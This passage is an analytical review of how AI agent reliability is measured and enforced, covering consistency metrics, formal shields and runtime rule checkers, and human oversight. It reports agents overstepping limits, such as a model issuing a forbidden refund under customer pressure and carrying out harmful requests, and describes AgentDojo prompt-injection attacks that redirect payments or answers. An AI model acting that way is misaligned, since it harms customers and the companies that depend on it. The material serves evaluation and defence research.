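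The preprint used a different formula, and four readers independently noticed that it was wrong. Princeton University's *Methodology* page, archived before the correction, divides the variance by p(1 − p) instead of by 0.25. It uses the sample variance, which is K/(K − 1) times p(1 − p) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio is therefore 1.25 unless all the runs agree, which makes the score −0.25. The software raised this to 0, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in two.

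| Successes in 5 runs | pass^2 | Consistency, original formula | Consistency, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected score is symmetrical, so an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. The team intended this in order to separate consistency from accuracy. With only five runs, the score is somewhat generous. An agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.20 instead of 0, because five tosses can never split in half and sometimes split four to one or five to zero.

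Two further metrics compare the steps the agent took in its successful runs. The first compares how often it used each type of action. The second compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose a refund agent looks up the customer, then the booking, and then cancels. In another run, it looks up the booking before the customer, and then cancels. Both runs use the same actions equally often, so they score 1 on the first metric. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two substitutions, so they score 0.33 on the second. The last consistency metric covers variation in resources such as cost and time. The team averages the two metrics for steps, then weights outcomes, steps and resources equally.

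### Scoring robustness and safety

Robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = min(altered accuracy / normal accuracy, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. The team computes this ratio for technical faults, for changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and for reworded instructions, then averages the three.

The safety score is one minus the risk, where risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Low, medium and high severity violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and if a task has several violations, only the most severe counts. Suppose an agent breaks a constraint in 4 of 100 tasks, with two low violations, one medium and one high. The average severity is 0.5, so the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 and the safety score is 0.98.

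A safety score of 0.98 sounds reassuring even when the agent has done something seriously harmful, so the team leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

GPT-4o reads the record of each run and rates the severity of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions classify the exposure of personal data as a high-severity error, with a rating of 6 to 8. But when the team converts ratings into weights, it counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. An agent that reveals a stranger's travel plans might therefore incur only half the maximum penalty.

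### Testing fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning over several steps, and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that other researchers had verified as free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. They attribute the remaining variation to computing effects such as rounding and server load, and warn that agents running at higher temperatures may be less reliable than these results suggest.

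For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. For the interface test, the team renamed fields and changed formats, such as rewriting a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. For the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of running into a problem such as a timeout or a server error.

The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate makes it seem. In the team's published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%. High scores may therefore reflect both how few faults reached the agent and how well it handled them.

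### What the team found

Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. On the overall leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The essay's figures came from the faulty formula and an earlier set of 14 models, so the tracker's higher scores are not evidence of progress.

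Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order, a pattern the team calls "what but not when". All 15 agents on the leaderboard score higher for consistency in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Changing the order is harmless when an agent looks up two records, but it matters if the agent sometimes checks a customer's identity after reading out her itinerary.

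The agents handled technical faults better than reworded instructions. Eight of the 15 have a perfect score for faults, but none does for rewording, where scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording cost most leading models little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the few tools in τ-bench's airline tasks limit the damage a misreading can do, whereas an agent on the open web may run an entirely different search.

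Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones often matched or beat them on consistency. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more between runs. However, the four most accurate agents on the leaderboard also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, which complicates this explanation. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

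Recent models violate constraints much less often. The least accurate agent broke a constraint in 33% of tasks and the most accurate in 1%. On τ-bench the most common violation was financial, such as a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the leaderboard ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was at least medium in severity.

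### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The team's main finding is that large gains in accuracy over 24 months brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the Princeton University tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

On the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare because an agent that fails five times out of six already scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves it much less room to improve on reliability than on accuracy.

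Four of the agents illustrate the difficulty. The last column, which is not on the leaderboard, gives the chance that an agent will succeed at a task again after succeeding once. It can be calculated from accuracy and outcome consistency if both come from the same five runs.

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Tasks with a violation | Chance that a success repeats |
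|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 33% | 63% |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 9% | 72% |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 6% | 95% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1% | 94% |

The weakest agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it fails so regularly. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time, as expected from the formula. A model's consistency score can fall as it improves from very poor to mediocre, even though the mediocre model serves customers better. Rabanser and colleagues saw a related effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

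Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, but it can hardly rise because its scores already lie between 0.84 and 0.99. About three-quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the top and bottom of the leaderboard comes from predictability.

A fairer comparison is how much of the gap to a perfect score each measure closes. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy closes 76% of its gap and reliability closes 52%. Reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw ranges suggest. The lag disappears if consistency is defined as the chance that a success repeats, which rises from 63% to 94% and so closes 84% of its gap. These figures compare agents rather than track change over time, so they cannot replace the team's trend lines, but they show that the result depends strongly on the choice of scale.

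The team would reply that the chance of a repeated success rises with accuracy almost by definition, and that it designed its scores to remove this effect. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether something besides accuracy has changed. But an airline cares about accuracy and reliability together, and the more accurate agents are plainly more dependable for its purposes.

These results support the claim that accuracy leaves out important information. The two strongest agents in the table differ by one percentage point in accuracy, but one broke a constraint in 6% of tasks and the other in 1%. A company that looked only at accuracy would have little reason to prefer either.

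### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. People who expect trust to come from better models would say one of them, that reliability is redundant because a model that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely give every answer with full confidence. The researchers agree that this holds at 100% accuracy. They compare it to fairness in classifiers, since a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more of them for one group than for another. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two models with the same score can fail in very different ways, and a company can only put guardrails around failures it can identify in advance.

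The other objection is that people don't always want reliability. A brainstorming assistant that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but useless, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly when something unexpected happens. The team answers that users can reweight or drop any dimension that conflicts with their goals. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for a single overall score, since changing the weights may change the agents' ranking.

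In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues add reasons they might be wrong. They concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments to keep their expectations from influencing it. They also consider whether, at very high accuracy, it would no longer matter how agents fail in the remaining cases. They think this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes autonomous work, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it.

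Finally, they concede that reliability may still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results reaches perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

That expectation is close to the opposing view. If each tenfold cut in failures takes the same effort, and effort is steady, failures shrink by a constant factor each year, which steadily doubling time horizons also imply. The two views then differ mostly about speed. Going from 80% to 99.9% accuracy means cutting failures by a factor of 200, or between seven and eight halvings. Under the formula of Sinha and colleagues, failures on a fixed set of tasks would roughly halve each time the horizon doubled. The improvement would then take about two and a half years if the horizon doubled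 every four months, and four and a half if it doubled every seven. The Princeton team in effect predicts that it will take longer.

### Other tests of repetition and stress

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied repeated tool calls. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. A typical task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1.0.

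The models mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87. They were less consistent in the arguments they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, with an average of 0.69. Their final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Yagubyan therefore advises developers to test an agent's tool calls rather than its prose.

The stable order seems to contradict the Princeton finding, since both studies measured order by counting edits. Task length is a likely reason for the difference. Yagubyan's hard tasks took about three tool calls on average, which leaves little room for variation, while the hardest GAIA tasks take six steps or more.

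Variation in tool order was also associated with failure. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task into two halves by how much their tool sequences varied. In the half with less variation, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Variation in arguments had no significant relation to success, because many of the differences were as trivial as "Alice" and "alice". Such variation would not always be harmless in a refund agent, because it could change the amount refunded. Wrong arguments or wrong information caused more than half of the τ-bench failures that Yao and colleagues examined.

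Yagubyan suggests using tool order as a warning signal in live systems, which is attractive because it does not require knowing the right answer. However, the evidence is only correlational. Some tasks may be hard in a way that causes both varied tool calls and failure. An unusual sequence would then indicate a hard request, not necessarily a bad run. The finding that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps is also less informative than it seems, since many tasks had only two or three steps.

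Vague requests also lowered consistency. Argument consistency was 0.52 on tasks such as "What should I focus on this week?", compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. The differences between models were smaller and not statistically significant. A company might therefore gain more by having customers enter their booking number and reason in a form than by switching to another model.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines several kinds of stress in one test. It borrows from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working. The paper describes an agent's reliability as a surface R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of runs that must all succeed, ε is how heavily the instructions have been altered, and λ is how often tools fail. An alteration counts as harmless if the correct final state of the database stays the same,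 so the test does not depend on comparing texts.

The experiments tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with altered ones, and to 84.0% when tools also failed. Besides rewording, the alterations included irrelevant details and mid-request corrections, which real customers also supply.

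Gupta also compared two scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model. ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 81% of faults. Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reflects on its failures, recovered from 67%. A more elaborate scaffold may therefore make a model less reliable under stress, though each figure is based on only about 50 faults.

Other results rest on even less evidence. Gupta reports that limits on how often an agent may call a tool did the most harm, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. There were 80 runs of each kind, so the difference is four runs. Gupta also claims that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the published results by domain show gaps between pass@1 and pass^2 of 0 to 12.5 percentage points. Each combination of conditions had only two runs, the minimum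 for measuring repetition.

### Using the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues want companies to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial environment, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. The minimum scores would depend on the agent's autonomy. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so an unreliable suggestion is usually only a nuisance. When an airline's agent issues refunds by itself, no one reviews the result. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks might therefore be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable for issuing refunds.

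The company pays for such failures. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. The team believes systematic testing would have exposed the problem. This is plausible, but nobody has applied the team's metrics to that chatbot.

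A company can use a measured violation rate to estimate how much harm to expect, but measurement alone does not prevent violations. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has a violation rate of 1%, so an airline using it to handle 10,000 requests a day would see about 100 violations daily.

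## The view that guarantees must come from outside the model

Some people look for guarantees outside the model because neither the probabilities it assigns to actions nor its success rate in tests is enough reason to trust one particular action. An airline may know that its agent breaks a rule in 1% of requests, but it still can't tell whether the next refund will be one of them. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model's billions of weights either. However, a rule such as "no refund before the identity check" fits on one line, and a short program can test every proposed action against it. On this view, the model may propose any action, but the program controls which ones reach the database.

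Statistical methods such as voting over small steps and conformal prediction reduce or bound the share of errors over many cases. A working checker rules out a violation in every case, as long as the rule captures what the airline wants and the checker has the right facts. Most of the disagreement about this view concerns those two conditions.

### Proposing plans and testing them

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can neither plan reliably nor check their own plans, but are good at guessing plans that other software can check. They proposed a loop in which the model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible at its point in the plan, or whether a trip stays within budget.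 Soft critics judge qualities such as style and may be language models.

If every hard critic accepts the plan, it goes to the user. Otherwise a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. The criticism can range from "try again" to a list of every error. People help build the critics' description of the domain, and users help clarify their requests, but nobody has to coach the model between attempts.

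This loop is sound if every plan it accepts is correct, and complete if it finds a correct plan whenever one exists. Soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, but completeness depends on the model, because a critic that only accepts or rejects plans can't supply a correct one if the model never generates it.

The group's experiments with GPT-4-era models show both properties. On Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of 600 problems. With criticism from VAL, a program that checks plans, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds, and on a set of logistics problems it reached 70%. The researchers also disguised the blocks puzzles by renaming the objects and actions, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. The success rate with VAL's criticism then reached only about 10%, because the model had trouble guessing plausible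 plans. Even so, every plan that VAL accepted was correct according to VAL's description of the puzzle.

The critic has to be outside the model because a model may be a poor judge of its own work. When GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, criticising its own answers made its results worse, because it passed over correct colourings it had already found. Models have improved greatly since then, and a better model needs fewer rounds of criticism, but the reason to trust the result is still that the critic has checked it.

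A complete plan suits a travel itinerary better than a conversation. The refund agent doesn't know at the start whether the customer will pass the identity check or what else she will ask for, so it also needs a check on each action as it comes up.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a formal rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed shields for agents that learn by trial and error and would otherwise try dangerous actions. One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. The controller has to learn which water levels save energy, but it must never let the tank overflow or run dry. After every change, it must also keep the inflow valve at the same setting for at least three seconds.

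The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The part of the rule about the water level is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100).

Software then turns the rule into an automaton, a diagram whose states record whatever matters about the past. For the tank, this includes how recently the valve changed. One extra state means the controller has broken the rule.

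The designer also supplies an abstraction, a rough description of what the environment might do. In this one, up to 1 litre flows out of the tank each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction needs no probabilities, and it leaves out energy use, which the agent has to learn.

Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a game between the controller and the environment, with 602 states in this example. The shield needs the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep the rule for ever, whatever the environment does. A standard method starts with W₀, all the states in which the controller has not yet broken the rule, and removes the traps step by step:

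Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every observation l, some action a leads to a state in Wᵢ}.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W is the safe set. If δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state g after observing l, the permitted actions are

{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}.

The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in, so opening it at 94 could bring the level to the forbidden 100. A program that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open and then have no way to stop the overflow without breaking the three-second rule.

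A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or correct the agent's choice afterward if necessary. An airline that rents its model from another company would probably use the second method, because it works even when the model can't be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule and forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction.

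They tested shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents followed the rules, scored at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training.

### One rule for the refund desk

The state of a language-model agent is a transcript that keeps growing. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an irreversible call has already run. Its shield looks up which tool calls are permitted for each combination of facts. The agent is always permitted to halt and hand over to a person.

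Suppose that the airline's refund tool takes a booking number and an amount, and that the agent makes one call per step. Let "verify" be true at a step where the agent successfully matches the customer to the owner of the booking, and "refund" at a step where it calls the refund tool. Let "within" be true if the amount is no higher than the price paid. The rule that the agent must not pay a refund before it verifies the customer's identity, or pay more than she paid, is then

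(G ¬refund ∨ (¬refund U verify)) ∧ G(refund → within).

The first bracket holds if the agent either never pays a refund or pays none until it has verified the customer. The first alternative is necessary because "until" in this logic requires the awaited event to happen eventually, and a customer who only asks about baggage may never need an identity check.

The automaton has two ordinary states and a violation state.

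| Current state | Successful identity check | Refund within the price | Refund above the price | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Violation | Violation | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Violation | Verified |

Suppose the sick customer paid $420 and is writing in a hurry. The agent has her booking number and is trying to help quickly.

| Step | Proposed action | State before it | Shield's response |
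|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the booking | Unverified | Allow |
| 2 | Refund $420 | Unverified | Block: no identity check |
| 3 | Find her profile by email; it matches the booking | Unverified | Allow; the state becomes Verified |
| 4 | Refund $520, including a $100 goodwill payment | Verified | Block: above the price paid |
| 5 | Refund $420 | Verified | Allow |

The refund tool doesn't run at steps 2 and 4. Instead, the scaffold adds an error message stating the broken rule to the model's input, and the model proposes a different action. The shield works without information about why the agent proposed paying $520.

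This rule needs no planning ahead, because the agent can always refrain from paying. Planning becomes necessary if the airline also requires a refund directly after every cancellation, G(cancel → X refund). An agent that cancelled an unverified customer's trip would then have to break one of the two rules at the next step. The method that protects the water tank removes the state after such a cancellation from the safe set, so the shield blocks the cancellation itself.

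### Rule languages for language-model agents

Few airline employees can write temporal logic. In 2025 researchers began to design simpler languages for the same purpose. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents itself as the first framework to enforce customisable rules on language-model agents while they run. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to test and a response, such as rejecting the call.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, added rules about the sequence of events and the contents of the database. One rule for τ-bench's online shop closely resembles the one for the refund desk. Before opening an order, the agent must have found the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. Another rule restricts refunds to the original payment method or a gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase,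 Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, even though its prompt contained the rule.

Their system, Agent-C, translates the rules and the run so far into logical formulas. Before each tool call, a program called a solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule. If none could, the model must produce a different call. This test is weaker than the water-tank shield's, which requires that the agent can keep the rules whatever the environment does. This matters for rules that require a later action, because the continuation that would satisfy them may depend on a tool that turns out to be broken.

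Kamath and colleagues ran 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks three times each. They counted a task as complete only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

| Model and tasks | Runs that obey the policy, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
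| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |

The weaker model gained the most. The researchers also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer asked for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tasks when unrestricted and in none with Agent-C.

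Blocking actions can help an agent finish more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that a forbidden action often damages the database in a way the agent can't repair, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) supports this explanation with a checker that enforced 16 rules for the airline in τ²-bench. The checker refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the policy did not allow and eight wrong amounts of compensation. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points, and pass^2 rose from 0.26 to 0.44.

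*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan checked in advance with a monitor that runs during the conversation. The model writes its plan as a small program with branches. A proof tool called Dafny then checks whether every call has valid arguments, whether the plan can get stuck and whether every path through it obeys the policy. For example, Dafny rejects a plan that cancels any booking made within the last 24 hours without checking whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model has eight retries to repair its plan. The monitor later checks each call again, and if it blocks one, the model can see from the plan what it can do instead.

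With this system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the τ²-bench airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best of four alternatives. On the shop tasks it completed 90.4%, compared with 46.5%. The guarantee comes from the monitor. When GPT-5.4-mini used verified plans alone on the airline tasks, 12 violations remained, because a model can depart from a plan and some plans never pass every check. Adding the monitor reduced the violations to zero. Protection raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to about $0.80, because the model writes a new plan at every turn.

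He and colleagues define conformance as obeying the same specifications that their monitor enforces, so a monitor without bugs will always score 100%. They also corrected wrong specifications and added missing ones while auditing their results. A score of 100% therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that the specifications match the airline's policy.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, come closer to testing that. They had a language model turn the policy into rules, then scored the agent against a separate reference version of the policy. With the rules, the share of data-changing airline calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The number of compliant calls hardly changed, from 119 to 113, so the rules seem to have removed mostly bad calls. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the requirement to get the customer's confirmation,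 and a more permissive reading lowers it to 36.8%. In the online shop, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. An airline using rules that someone else had to interpret could more realistically expect small violation rates like these than zero.

### Tasks lost to blocking

A checker that blocked every action would never let an agent break a rule, so a checker's safety record means little without a count of the legitimate work it prevents. The τ²-bench airline tasks are a lenient test of whether a checker blocks too much. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the right response in 24 of the 50 tasks is to refuse, and excessive blocking does little damage in those tasks.

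The drop in completed tasks is clearer when the tasks are longer. He and colleagues tried 43 tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and a command line. Without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of them but broke a rule in eight of those. With Soteria it completed eight, all without a violation. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the violations were. One of the rules requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and some companies would accept violations of that rule to get five more tasks finished.

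Yu and colleagues found the largest losses in AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. In its banking tasks, rules that restricted payments to familiar recipients reduced the attackers' success rate from 46.5% to zero, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one ordinary task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the recipient's account number appears only in the bill, so the rules block the payment. In the Slack tasks, fixing one faulty rule stopped the 15 attacks out of 105 that had still succeeded, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

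Some over-blocking happens because the language model misreads the policy. A telephone company's policy required its agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Any company that keeps its transcripts could run the same test.

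Even a correct restriction can lower an agent's success rate if the agent fails to find a permitted solution. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents on 82 tasks, each with a known solution that a strict security policy allowed. Success rates across three policy conditions were 72.5%, 66.9% and 65.1%. Because every task could be solved within the policy, a more capable agent could in principle avoid this drop.

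Researchers often don't know how many blocks were mistakes. *POLAR* (2026) reports 1,745 blocked decisions, and in the airline tasks it blocked the tool for changing flights most often. However, nobody had labelled which of these calls were harmful, so researchers can't tell from the log how many blocks prevented harm and how many hindered customers. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a busy refund desk would need many people to handle false alarms.

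### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI systems in general, including much more powerful ones. The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes.

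The guarantee may be a probability. If φ is the specification, π the system's policy and M the world model, the verifier might have to prove that

P(π violates φ, according to M) ≤ ε

for some very small ε. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the standards for critical infrastructure. They think that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with those without them.

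The water tank is a small example of the proposal, in which the abstraction serves as the world model, the temporal formula as the specification and the game solver as the verifier. The refund desk shows that the general case is much harder. Software can enforce the rule about identity checks because it can observe tool calls, but to prove that almost no money reaches impostors, the airline would need a model of how often impostors know a customer's email address. The experiments with language-model agents support enforcing rules about tool calls, but they don't yet show that anyone can build a world model trustworthy enough to support guarantees about what happens in the world.

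### Objections and replies

Critics say that a formal guarantee moves the risk of error from the model to the rules. A shield would enforce the refund rule perfectly but still allow two mistakes. The rule compares each refund separately with the price paid, so a verified customer could receive $420 twice. It also covers only refunds, so the agent could tell a stranger the travel dates before the identity check.

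Automatic translation adds its own errors. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the airline's policy, 29 of the 79 candidate rules could not work as written. In the online shop, a sentence telling the agent to start by authenticating the customer became a rule that blocked every tool until she was authenticated, including the tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. Their software finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but two rules that pass separately can still block each other.

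Defenders reply that people can find and fix errors in rules much more easily than errors in a model. If the airline changes the refund rule to limit the total of all refunds, the change applies to every later conversation, but retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. Writing the rules can also be quick. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each set of tasks to write 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. Kamath and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules, and a small agent performed exactly as well with them as with the handwritten ones. That is only one result with one agent, and the faulty candidates in the airline study are a good reason to test generated rules before using them.

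Even a correct rule can fail to ensure safety if the world model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues promise safety only while the environment fits the abstraction. If the water tank had a leak, the level could fall faster than the abstraction allows, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Agent-C's guarantee similarly depends on no other program changing the database during a run. At the refund desk, an impostor with access to the customer's email account would pass the identity check, and the shield would allow the refund.

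Proponents reply that a shield needs to be right about very little. The tank's abstraction covers only the possible flows, and a designer who is unsure of a limit can choose a more cautious one, though the shield will then block more actions. Software can also check for failed assumptions. Soteria stops the run if a tool returns a result that its description rules out, although by then that call has already taken place. Alshiekh and colleagues add that without some model of the danger, nobody could say which actions are unsafe. This is a good answer for a database with a dozen tools, but less convincing for an agent on the open web, where the designer can't list everything that might happen.

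This view has the most difficulty with tasks that nobody can specify, such as giving a good travel recommendation or an honest apology. The checks in *NOMOS* cover tool calls but not what the agent says. One attack on AgentDojo's travel tasks succeeded because it aimed to change the agent's answer to the user, so there was no tool call to block. Kambhampati and colleagues would use soft critics for tasks that cannot be specified, but those critics can themselves be language models and carry no guarantee.

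Defenders of this view don't need to specify the whole task to make it safer. An airline can leave the conversation to the model and write rules only for payments, cancellations and access to personal data, where mistakes are serious and software can check the relevant facts. These rules cover much of what could go wrong at a refund desk, but not everything the airline promises its customers. A shield can confirm that the customer typed "yes" before the refund tool ran, but if the agent described the refund badly, she may have agreed to something she didn't understand. A person who read the message before approving it might have noticed.

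## The view that trust depends on the people who work with the model

An agent can follow all of the airline's rules and still cancel a trip that the customer meant to keep. Researchers who study how people work with AI therefore say that a decision deserves trust only if the agent understood what people want and people rely on the agent when, and only when, it is right. Gu listed both subjects in the call for the IJCAI workshop.

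A better model or a stricter checker doesn't guarantee either condition. No model can know an intention that the customer has not expressed, and a clerk who approves every refund adds no protection. In experiments, agents do much worse when instructions leave something out, which strongly supports the concern about understanding. Experiments give less support to the common practice of supervising agents by having a person approve each action.

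### Relying on an agent only when it is right

Suppose the airline's agent proposes refunds and a clerk decides whether to approve them. Researchers call it over-reliance if she approves a refund that the rules forbid, and under-reliance if she rejects a correct refund or works it out from scratch. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. To measure it, the airline needs to know what share of the correct proposals she accepts and what share of the wrong ones.

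*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, describes a case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The people would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. To beat the AI, they would have had to overrule it mainly where it was wrong. If the two made errors independently, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the questions (1 − 0.27 × 0.45), so the team often chose a wrong answer when the right one was available.

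### The work that automation leaves behind

Long before language models existed, engineers knew that supervising machines was difficult. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls handled normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest, which is often the hardest part of the job.

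The operator also gets little practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must react quickly to a failure has no time to do this.

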